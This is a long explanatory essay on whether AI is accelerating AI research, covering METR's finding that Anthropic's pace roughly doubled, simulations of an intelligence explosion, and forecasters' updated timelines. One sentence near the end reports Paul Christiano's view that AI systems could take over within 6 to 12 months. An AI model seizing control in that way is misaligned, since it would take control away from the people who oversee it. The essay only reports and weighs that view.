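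If research tasks must be done one after another, the work that AI leads could not by itself have doubled the pace of research. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly, research would speed up by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A doubling therefore requires either large gains in the work that people still lead or projects that no longer wait for people at each step. METR's finding that AI mainly assists researchers fits with large gains in the work that people lead.

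The index measures how work is divided, not how fast progress is, so a high score could accompany slow progress if the automated work contributes little. Anthropic also acknowledges the risks of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The results are hard to compare with other companies' because there is no standard method.

OpenAI has not had a comparable outside assessment. It says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, but this is a statement about a goal, not a measurement. In November, it published a record of improvements in its pretrained models' perplexity and proposed that companies use this measure to monitor the pace of AI development, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

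Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to guessing among eight equally likely options. Unlike a benchmark score, it isn't capped at 100%, and a company can calculate it in the same way for years. But it covers only pretraining, so it wouldn't show an acceleration that came from reinforcement learning. Companies' figures would also be comparable only if they tested their models on the same text and divided it into pieces in the same way.

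### Can a company's researchers be 12 times as productive and its progress only twice as fast?

In informal polls at Anthropic, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because making individuals more productive doesn't make the company more productive by the same amount.

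Other surveys produced much smaller figures. METR's *Featured Research* describes one of 349 technical workers in early 2026, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thinks there are reasons to doubt even these estimates. The survey covered a wider group of workers using earlier models, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's polls, but it shows how much self-reported gains depend on whom researchers ask and when.

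Controlled experiments avoid self-reports but have become harder to run. METR began a second trial of AI coding tools in August 2025, with 10 developers from its first trial and 47 new ones, all paid $50 an hour. Participants had to specify their tasks in advance. METR found that the developers and tasks that dropped out could be those AI helped most, so its measurements could be far too low. Self-reports are often too high, so the true gain probably lies between the two, but that range is wide.

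The rate of progress gives another way to estimate the gain. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the pace of progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, its effect has been the same as multiplying research labour by about 2.5. This is consistent with Kwa's conclusion, based on how much code Anthropic's staff were merging, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The agreement is only loose, because his estimate was for the second quarter of 2026 and METR's is for October, and both the exponent and the 80% are rough judgements.

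If the gain in research labour had really been 12-fold, the same rule would give a pace almost four times as fast, which is outside METR's range. The self-reports could still be accurate for some tasks. Staff might be thinking of work they now delegate to AI, such as writing code, and leaving out the time spent waiting for experiments or deciding what to do next.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

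Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to check whether AI had reached self-sustaining acceleration. In September 2026, they estimated that such acceleration would require each additional ECI point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was 9% per point, which is below that threshold.

The threshold follows from figures given earlier. With a slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural logarithm, one more point takes 1/6.5, or about 15%, more effective compute. If training compute is fixed, algorithms have to supply all of it. When *r* is 1, research effort must grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency just to keep the growth rate constant, so a point has to add 15% to research effort. For other values,

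required gain per point = 15% / *r*.

A fourfold increase in engineers' productivity over a rise of 16 ECI points is an actual gain of ln 4 / 16, or 8.7% per point, which is 56% of the threshold when *r* is 1. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the productivity gain, which economists call uplift. The last column gives the *r* at which the feedback would just sustain itself.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | *r* needed |
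|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.7% | 2.7 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.0 |

The earlier estimates of the return to labour ranged from 0.33 to 2.5. A fourfold uplift would be enough only at the highest estimate, which assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year and attributes all of that improvement to researchers. If most of the improvement comes from experimental compute, even a 12-fold uplift would not be enough.

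These figures are averages over the whole period since coding agents appeared, but the loop's current strength depends on the latest gains. A fourfold uplift might combine a 1.5-fold gain over the first eight points with a 2.7-fold gain over the next eight. The return would then have risen from about 5% to about 12% per point, and an *r* of 1.25 would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

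Even taken at face value, Anthropic's polls aren't enough to confirm that productivity gains have reached the threshold of 15% per point. Self-reported productivity doubled in a few months, which would exceed the threshold only if models improved by less than 4.5 points in that time. If models were improving by 30 points a year, twice the recent public rate, they would gain 4.5 points in under two months. At that rate, a doubling over four months would mean a gain of about 7% per point.

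Cunningham and colleagues write that, to improve the calibration, outsiders most need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data and the different uses of compute, and how much of the research AI contributes. METR had access to much of this information at Anthropic, but a public calibration still has to use outside estimates.

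### A doubled pace below the threshold

The 9% estimate is consistent with METR's doubling. A feedback loop at 56% of the threshold can't sustain itself, but it is strong enough to double the pace of progress.

The reasoning is the same as in Davidson's calculation of what happens below the threshold while compute keeps growing. Suppose *r* is 1, and training compute and research effort from outside the loop grow steadily. Each point of progress from these sources eventually leads to 0.56 of a further point, which leads to another 0.32, and so on. Progress therefore becomes about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)), and then stays at that rate.

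In a more sceptical estimate from September 2026, Naam drew on the model by Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Its strength would then be 0.1 to 0.2 of the threshold and, by the same formula, it would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run. METR's central estimate of a doubling, mostly due to AI, is well above this. But the bottom of METR's range, at which AI has made progress about 1.2 times as fast, is compatible with Naam's estimate.

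METR's result doesn't refute Naam's view outright, because progress could be fast for a year even if the feedback loop is weak. In the Jones model, a sudden improvement in AI tools speeds up progress immediately, but progress then slows again as ideas become harder to find.

Naam also argues that public data show no runaway acceleration, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. His essay appeared before METR published its findings on unreleased models. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

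His point about maintaining the pace still matters. A steady ECI slope doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing, because progress might have slowed without it. The same possibility affects METR's comparison. If ideas are getting harder to find and Anthropic's progress would otherwise have slowed to 0.8 times its earlier rate, the present pace is 2.5 times what it would have been without AI, not 1.7 times. So if research is getting harder, any given rate of progress implies a larger contribution from AI, but AI also has to keep improving to sustain that rate.

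### Could growing spending explain the acceleration?

Garicano and Imas found that each unit of AI progress now costs more than the last, and progress may be faster only because companies are spending more. METR's finding on training compute answers only part of this objection, because companies also spend money on experiments, staff and AI agents. Spending on agents pays for the same research labour whose effect METR is trying to measure. Growth in the number of agents is part of the feedback if better models caused it, but it also depends on how much money the company can raise.

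Frontier AI companies' revenue has been growing faster, which makes the objection more plausible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annualised rate, eightfold in early 2026. He notes that this provides more money for compute.

Much of that acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of companies that grow at different speeds. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

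The same effect could make the frontier ECI accelerate. If a company that is improving its models faster than the others overtakes them, the frontier steepens at that moment even if every company's own pace is constant. METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past. If Anthropic's research budget had grown tenfold every year, its research effort would have grown at a steady rate and, under the Jones model, progress would have been steady too. Explaining the acceleration by spending would therefore require showing that Anthropic's research spending grew by a larger multiple than before, or that the money bought more.

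The finding also covers only one company, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. Other companies may be gaining less from AI or may have started from a faster pace. Until someone examines their internal data in the same way, Anthropic's results are only suggestive about the rest of the industry.

### Does a doubled rate mean that acceleration will continue?

A doubled rate of progress could be temporary, lasting, or one point in a continuing rise. We can't tell which from a single year's total progress. Suppose Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times its old value in October 2025 and stayed there. In the following year, it would make as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace. If its pace instead rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old value over that year, it would make the same total progress but finish the year moving almost 50% faster than in the first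 case.

At an original rate of 15 points a year, the gap between the two paths peaks at 3.4 points halfway through the year. An unusually good or bad model could easily hide a gap of that size. If both trends continued for a second year, the steadily accelerating path would finish more than 25 points ahead, so another year of data would be far more informative than a closer analysis of the first.

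In September 2026, the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 card then gave 1.7, and METR later gave 1.9. Estimates would rise like this if progress were still speeding up, because each new model would lie above the line through the older ones. But the first figure is a lower bound, and all three fall within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the rise could also be due to chance or differences in method.

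The public and internal records are also hard to combine into a single trend. The public frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. If Anthropic's earlier pace was also 15, a 1.9-fold acceleration brings it to about 28. Each rate is almost twice the one before, which looks like the continuing rise an intelligence explosion would produce. But the first two rates describe the best public models from any company, and the third describes one company's internal models on a different index. The causes probably differ too, since reasoning models explain much of the first change and AI assistance much of the second.

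METR found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and it concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and it isn't confident in its present view. Even without a bottleneck, the loop could still be below the threshold, as in the calculation with a strength of 0.56, where nothing blocks progress but the pace levels off.

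Even a much larger speed-up would not settle the question on its own, because a loop at 75% of the threshold eventually makes progress four times as fast without acceleration ever becoming self-sustaining. The gain in research productivity per ECI point is a more direct test. If 16 more points brought another fourfold uplift, the loop would be no stronger than before, however large the total uplift. If they brought a 12-fold uplift instead, the loop would be at the threshold for an *r* of 1.

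## How fast could an intelligence explosion run, and what would end it?

A feedback loop above the threshold makes progress accelerate, but the acceleration could be a brief burst or could produce a decade of progress in a year. Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, simulated how large and how fast the explosion might be. Their simulation starts when AI systems take over all the research at a company, keeps compute fixed from then on, and runs until software can improve no further.

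### Simulating the years after full automation

The simulation measures software progress in doublings, where one doubling is an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress. Software therefore contributes four doublings a year, and a year of overall progress at the recent pace is worth eight.

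The simulation then follows three rules:

1. Full automation immediately shortens the doubling time. An eightfold speed-up cuts it from three months to 11 days.
2. Each doubling multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(*p*(1 − 1/*r*)), where *p* is the number of times the pace doubles if research labour doubles overnight. This is the growth equation of the Jones model with *p* in place of λ, because fixed experimental compute weakens the effect of extra labour.
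3. The returns to research effort, *r*, fall by the same amount with each doubling and reach zero at the limit of what software can do.

Davidson and Houlden drew random values for four inputs from the ranges below. The last two columns show how many years of progress would happen in the first year if one input took its lowest or highest value and the others stayed at their medians. These figures come from applying the three rules step by step. With every input at its median, the first year would contain 4.4 years of progress.

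| Input | Range | Median | First year, lowest value | First year, highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Response to extra labour (*p*) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

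At least three years of progress fit into one year in 57% of all the random draws, and at least ten years do in 18%. For a period of four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously.

The two results depend on different inputs. Making three years of progress in one year doesn't require acceleration. An eightfold speed-up in software makes overall progress four times as fast even with compute fixed, so that pace only has to avoid falling too quickly. Making ten years of progress in one year requires *r* to stay high for a long time. It also requires the limits to be at least ten years of progress away, which rules out 40% of the draws before the simulation begins.

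With median inputs, software progress accelerates surprisingly little. Its speed peaks in less than five months, at only about a third faster than just after automation. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress at today's pace, most of it from the initial jump. The second year brings about 1.4 years of progress and the third only half a year, which is slower than today because compute is no longer growing.

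The acceleration ends so early because the third rule makes *r* fall in a straight line from its starting value to zero. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits (in general, the fraction is 1 − 1/*r*, using the starting value of *r*). Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this rule could be badly wrong in either direction. If *r* instead stayed at 1.2 until software was within a factor of ten of its limits, the same median inputs would produce ten years of progress in about ten months. So the assumed path of *r* can matter as much as its starting value.

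Two variants give similar results for three years of progress in one year. The first allows for the time it takes to train new models, which barely changes the probabilities. The second starts from today's AI and automates research gradually. It raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but it also uses a higher *r* and more distant limits because it begins before researchers have used up the easier ideas.

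### Measurements and guesses behind the inputs

Nobody can measure the initial speed-up before full automation, so Davidson and Houlden compared several indirect estimates. Five AI researchers considered Forethought's scenario of 30 AI copies per person, running at 30 times the speed. Their answers imply a tenfold speed-up in software progress when they estimated the total directly, and 28-fold when they estimated each source of improvement separately. A simple formula that allows for duplicated work gives 15-fold, with 30 times the speed multiplying progress by 5.5 and 30 times the copies multiplying it by only 2.8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of eightfold, partly because less capable AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

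The estimate of *r* begins with data, but reaches its final value through a series of adjustments:

| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More capable researchers are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy ideas at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
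| Software progress up to 2030 uses up some of the remaining ideas | 1.2 |

Only the first value comes directly from data on research effort and results. The step from 3 to 1.7 uses the ratio of two measured doubling times for image recognition (9 and 16 months) as a proxy for the effect of fixed hardware. The other steps are judgements, some loosely supported by small experiments or studies of human productivity.

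Another judgement, which is at the centre of the dispute over compute bottlenecks, is how much of software progress comes from labour rather than experiments. The median case sets labour's share at 0.5. Reducing it to a third, the share of spending that Ho and Whitfill used, while keeping the model's other parameters fixed, lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress would then slow down from the first day.

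### How much better could software become?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the possible gain in software efficiency at about 13 orders of magnitude in its summary and about 12 in its detailed breakdown. Twelve orders of magnitude is a trillionfold gain. By the earlier conversion, that is about 180 ECI points, or 12 years of progress at the recent pace.

A person's brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, it learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would be an improvement of five orders of magnitude. Forethought guesses that another seven orders of magnitude may be possible beyond that.

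In a later estimate, Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 operations for the first automated researcher and list ways an AI system could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain-sized model | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only studying relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data and explanations | 3 to 300 times |
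| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together these multiply to a gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range was extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they lowered the top to 10. Adding 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with human learning gives the 6 to 16 used in the simulation.

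The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling laws to the brain. Under these laws, a model should get about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, but a person who takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years receives only about 10^9. On this view, the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller model with more data could match it using much less computation. But the laws describe language models, and brains may need less data to learn. Without this item, the product falls to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

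History offers little support for gains this large. By the estimate discussed earlier, the training efficiency of language models improved by just over four orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, and much of that depended on growing compute. Still, the human brain is evidence that a system can learn far more efficiently than current AI, so the first few orders of magnitude are better supported than the rest.

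### Why growth can't continue to infinity

Software efficiency could reach infinity only by doubling infinitely many times in a finite period. Any limit on efficiency rules this out, however quickly the doublings come. Some limit must exist because every task takes at least a little computation. For example, no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. In the simulation's median case, software efficiency can double 88 times before it reaches the limit.

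Better chips, and more of them, would raise the limit but not remove it. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation must use. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude on Earth, and by another nine if it used all the Sun's energy. Adding 12 orders of magnitude from software gives a total of 32, or only about 106 doublings of effective compute.

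Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Developers can test some post-training improvements within a day, but training a new model currently takes months, which limits how fast progress can go. Possible improvements might also run out before the explosion reached its top speed.

Progress would probably follow the S-shaped curve mentioned earlier, but it can start to slow long before it nears its limits. In the median simulation, progress stops accelerating after one-sixth of the possible doublings.

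### Growth spurts

Acceleration is also short-lived in the growth spurts described earlier, where AI can improve only one part of training. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Here *A* is overall efficiency, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI can improve only the second. If *s* is the second process's share of total compute, a 1% improvement in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by *s*%. As *A*₂ improves, *s* shrinks, so each further 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by less.

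For overall efficiency to accelerate, the feedback has to outweigh this loss. Cunningham and colleagues' condition then becomes

φ + *m* × *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1,

where φ is the effect of past progress on further progress in the second process, and *m* is the strength of the path from overall efficiency, through AI capability, to new improvements in that process. If *s* is close to 1, this is almost the ordinary condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

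Suppose that φ is 0.5, *m* is 1 and the second process initially uses 90% of the compute. The left side of the condition is then 1.3, so progress accelerates. The acceleration ends when *s* drops to 75% and the left side falls to 1, which happens after *A*₂ has improved only threefold. By then overall efficiency has risen 2.5-fold, although perfecting the second process would eventually raise it tenfold.

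A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the first process as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and least with new architectures, which take many resources to test. A laboratory might therefore have several spurts with slower periods between them. Forecasts extrapolated from the middle of a spurt would be far too high, and those extrapolated from the end might be too low.

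### Acceleration in a narrow range of abilities

In the narrow acceleration described earlier, AI improves faster and faster at AI research but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration might also extend to many parts of mathematics and much of coding, where answers are easy to check.

Whether progress in broad abilities accelerates depends on how much those abilities gain from better algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks over time. Suppose the feedback loops have a combined strength of 1.1, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 0.1% for each 1% increase in efficiency. Suppose also that each 1% increase in efficiency weakens the effect of better algorithms on broad abilities by 0.2%. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, algorithms are improving about 26% faster than before, but broad abilities are improving about 21% more slowly.

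A narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, since coding and mathematics have many uses. Progress could also spread to other abilities if AI researchers found ways to train models on less data or to check answers that are currently hard to verify. But an index that leans towards easily checked tasks, such as the ECI or Anthropic's version of it, could show an acceleration well before one appeared in most occupations.

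### Forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Many of these dates are for when AI research will be automated, which is a separate question from how fast progress would be afterwards.

The largest update came from the AI Futures Project, which had published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three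 months earlier, the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had shortened its timelines only slightly.

They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
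| Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only those runs of their full model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on the same recent information about Anthropic. The full model also fit that information poorly. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Keeping only the runs that match the information assumes that the model is sound and its typical inputs were wrong. If the model is wrong, those rare runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached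 no strong conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses what she calls a naive extrapolation to calculate that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year of data can't establish that the acceleration is compounding.

Patel now believes AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Besides the analogy with mathematics, he points to growing use of AI inside companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much work researchers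 give to agents, but not how much progress results. His forecast for every field also depends on AI's broader abilities improving quickly, which is less certain than rapid progress in AI research.

Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano makes a similar argument from mathematics. He says Christiano told Patel in a November podcast interview that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause in development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating a serious possibility as the expected outcome.

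In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That is five years later than the project's latest forecast, but since the two models are closely related, much of the gap may come from the new data on Anthropic rather than a different theory of AI progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation now looks closer, but is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

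- **From more capable models to more research labour:** much stronger than he had thought, because two years' worth of progress on Anthropic's index produced far more labour than he expected.
- **From more labour to more total research effort:** slightly stronger. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottlenecks. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
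- **From more research effort to more capable models:** a bit stronger, because causes other than AI also seem to have made progress easier.

Davidson points out that doubting AI caused the acceleration doesn't necessarily give someone reason to think an explosion is less likely. If AI contributed less, then unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster, each unit of research effort must now bring more progress, which means a higher *r*.

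His main reservation is about the second link. If many of the best algorithms work only at ever larger scales, a lab with fixed compute would progress much more slowly than Anthropic has with growing compute. He concludes that the question of acceleration "could still go either way".

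## Do model generations still mean anything when progress accelerates?

Good stated his argument in terms of generations rather than years, so Chalmers had to add a timescale when he restated it. He claimed that AI far beyond human level would come "soon after" AI that surpasses the most intelligent person. He took "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable. When Chalmers later replied to his critics, he defined an intelligence explosion as a "rapid increase" in intelligence across generations, which makes speed part of the definition but gives no reason to expect it.

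### Equal steps on two calendars

Suppose every generation adds 5 ECI points and the first takes six months. The table shows when later generations arrive if each also takes six months, and if each takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Total gain (ECI points) | Arrival, constant length | Arrival, halving length | Yearly pace, halving length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 months | 6 months | 10 points |
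| 2 | 10 | 12 months | 9 months | 20 points |
| 3 | 15 | 18 months | 10.5 months | 40 points |
| 4 | 20 | 24 months | 11.3 months | 80 points |
| 5 | 25 | 30 months | 11.6 months | 160 points |
| 6 | 30 | 36 months | 11.8 months | 320 points |

If every model generation adds the same amount to the ECI, the ECI rises in a straight line when generations are equally long, but passes every finite value within a year when each takes half as long as the last. So we can't tell whether progress accelerates from the gain per generation unless we also know how long the generations last.

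The sixth generation in the faster series lasts less than six days. If developers needed at least a month for each generation, the pace would level off at 60 points a year after the third. That would be four times the recent public rate, but progress would be linear again unless the gain per generation grew.

Shorter generations don't speed up progress if the gains shrink just as fast, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. If each generation is half as long as the last and gains half as much, the gains add up to only 10 points in a year, the same pace as the constant series. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the same objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh.

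The length of a generation also depends on whether we measure it in the machines' time or in human observers' time. In the speed explosion described at the start, every generation takes two years of the machines' thinking time, but each one is shorter than the last for human observers. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) compares what the participants and human observers might experience. Forecasts of social effects need to measure generations in the observers' time.

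### What counts as a generation?

In current AI development, "generation" can mean at least four things:

- a new pretraining run, in which a developer trains a model from scratch
- a large jump in effective compute, such as tenfold or a hundredfold
- a new product name or version number
- a fixed gain in capability, such as 10 ECI points

For early language models, a new name, a new pretraining run, much more compute and new abilities largely came together. This was true of GPT-3, which Forethought describes as basically a scaled-up GPT-2 and which gained abilities such as writing working code. But OpenAI then made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold conversations, so it had a new product without new pretraining. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a faster and cheaper GPT-3.5.

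Reasoning models widened the gap between the definitions, because developers can make large gains by further training an existing base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on the same pretrained base as V3, released a month earlier. Version numbers can even rise while training compute falls. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

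Some new versions are barely distinguishable from their predecessors on the ECI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart, which is less than four weeks of progress at 15 points a year. The uncertainty in a single score can be much larger. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Two models that took the same tests share some of their errors, so the difference between them may be more certain than either score, but one point is still weak evidence of any improvement.

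By contrast, a hundredfold increase in effective compute adds about 30 points. A forecast of "five generations in a year" could therefore mean 5 points if each generation is a step like the one from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, or 150 points if each is a hundredfold increase.

### Does training time limit the explosion?

If every model generation needs a new pretraining run, a generation can't be shorter than that run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. Automated researchers might find a major improvement every week, but they would have to wait months for a model that combined these improvements.

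Davidson first considers a gradual transition, in which training runs get shorter as research speeds up. His rough best guess is that after full automation, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. For the whole development cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A lab can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

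In general, if the pace of progress would double after *N* doublings of efficiency without retraining, it takes *N* + 1 doublings with retraining. This matters most in the most extreme scenarios, such as when the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, where retraining makes the acceleration take twice as long. But *N* + 1 is finite whenever *N* is, so in this analysis retraining can slow an acceleration but can't make it fizzle out.

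The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson models this case with a system that took 100 days to train. Half of the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the system further. At first the further training makes little difference, because the earlier 100 days of training outweigh it. Effective training compute rises only 1.6-fold in the first 60 days and 2.5-fold in the first 100, but 13-fold by day 200.

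The next table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in his model.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row is faster partly because its initial software doubling time is half a month, compared with more than a month in the other rows. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training initially takes three months. He presents this as a rough research note, and it omits ways to improve automated researchers without a new training run, such as better prompts, software tools and ways of running models. These could make the explosion faster.

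The result also depends on converting efficiency into speed. Some training steps have to happen in sequence, and more chips or better algorithms may not shorten that sequence. For example, if reinforcement learning needs 100 successive rounds of practice on a task that takes the model eight hours, the rounds will take 33 days even with unlimited chips, unless the model itself works faster. This could become a larger problem as companies train models on longer tasks.

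### Shorter intervals or larger steps

Suppose research produces 15 ECI points a year and a company releases a model every four months, so each release adds 5 points. If research becomes twice as fast, the company can release a model every two months and still add 5 points each time, or keep its old schedule and add 10. Either way, progress doubles to 30 points a year, but the acceleration doesn't show up in the gain per release in the first case or in the number of releases in the second.

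With the same chips, a training run half as long uses half the compute, so by the earlier conversion the new model scores 4.5 points lower than it would after a full-length run. Eth and Davidson give the example of a laboratory that has two-month runs and then makes training 30 times as efficient. If it kept the run at two months and used the whole gain for capability, the new model would score about 22 points higher than the old one. It could instead cut the run to a third of its length, or 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain for capability, which would add about 15 points.

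Forethought expects companies to choose much shorter runs during an explosion, because a model that took months to train would be outdated when it was finished. A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose a laboratory trains one model after another on a fixed set of chips, and each run uses the best algorithms available when it starts. A model is then out of date by the length of its run, *T*, when it enters use, and by twice that when its successor replaces it. On average it is 1.5*T* behind the research. If better algorithms add *p* points a year, this delay costs 1.5*pT* points, while a longer run adds 6.5 × ln(*T*). The average score of the models in use is highest when

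*T* = 6.5 / (1.5 × *p*) ≈ 4.3/*p* years.

At 15 points a year, the best run length is about three and a half months. At 30 points it is seven and a half weeks, and at 100 points it is 16 days. In this model, faster research shortens each generation but leaves the gain per generation, *p* × *T*, at about 4.3 points.

Companies would probably release models more often and also make each release a larger improvement. Testing a model, preparing it for customers and deciding whether to release it don't automatically get faster when training runs get shorter. The longer these steps take, the more a company gains by saving up improvements for a larger release.

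### How quickly do new models arrive?

Writing about retraining in March 2025, Davidson put the gap between frontier model releases at one to two years. More recently, Epoch AI found that the median model to lead the ECI had stayed at the top for about seven weeks. Davidson was describing major new models, whereas a model can take the lead on the ECI by narrowly beating the previous record, so the two figures don't show a tenfold acceleration.

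Competition also shortens the time each model stays in the lead. If three companies each release a record-breaking model every 21 weeks and their schedules are evenly spaced, a new leader appears every seven weeks, even though no company has accelerated. Each leader may not have been used to build the next. At 15 ECI points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points, well within the uncertainty of Gemini 3 Pro's score.

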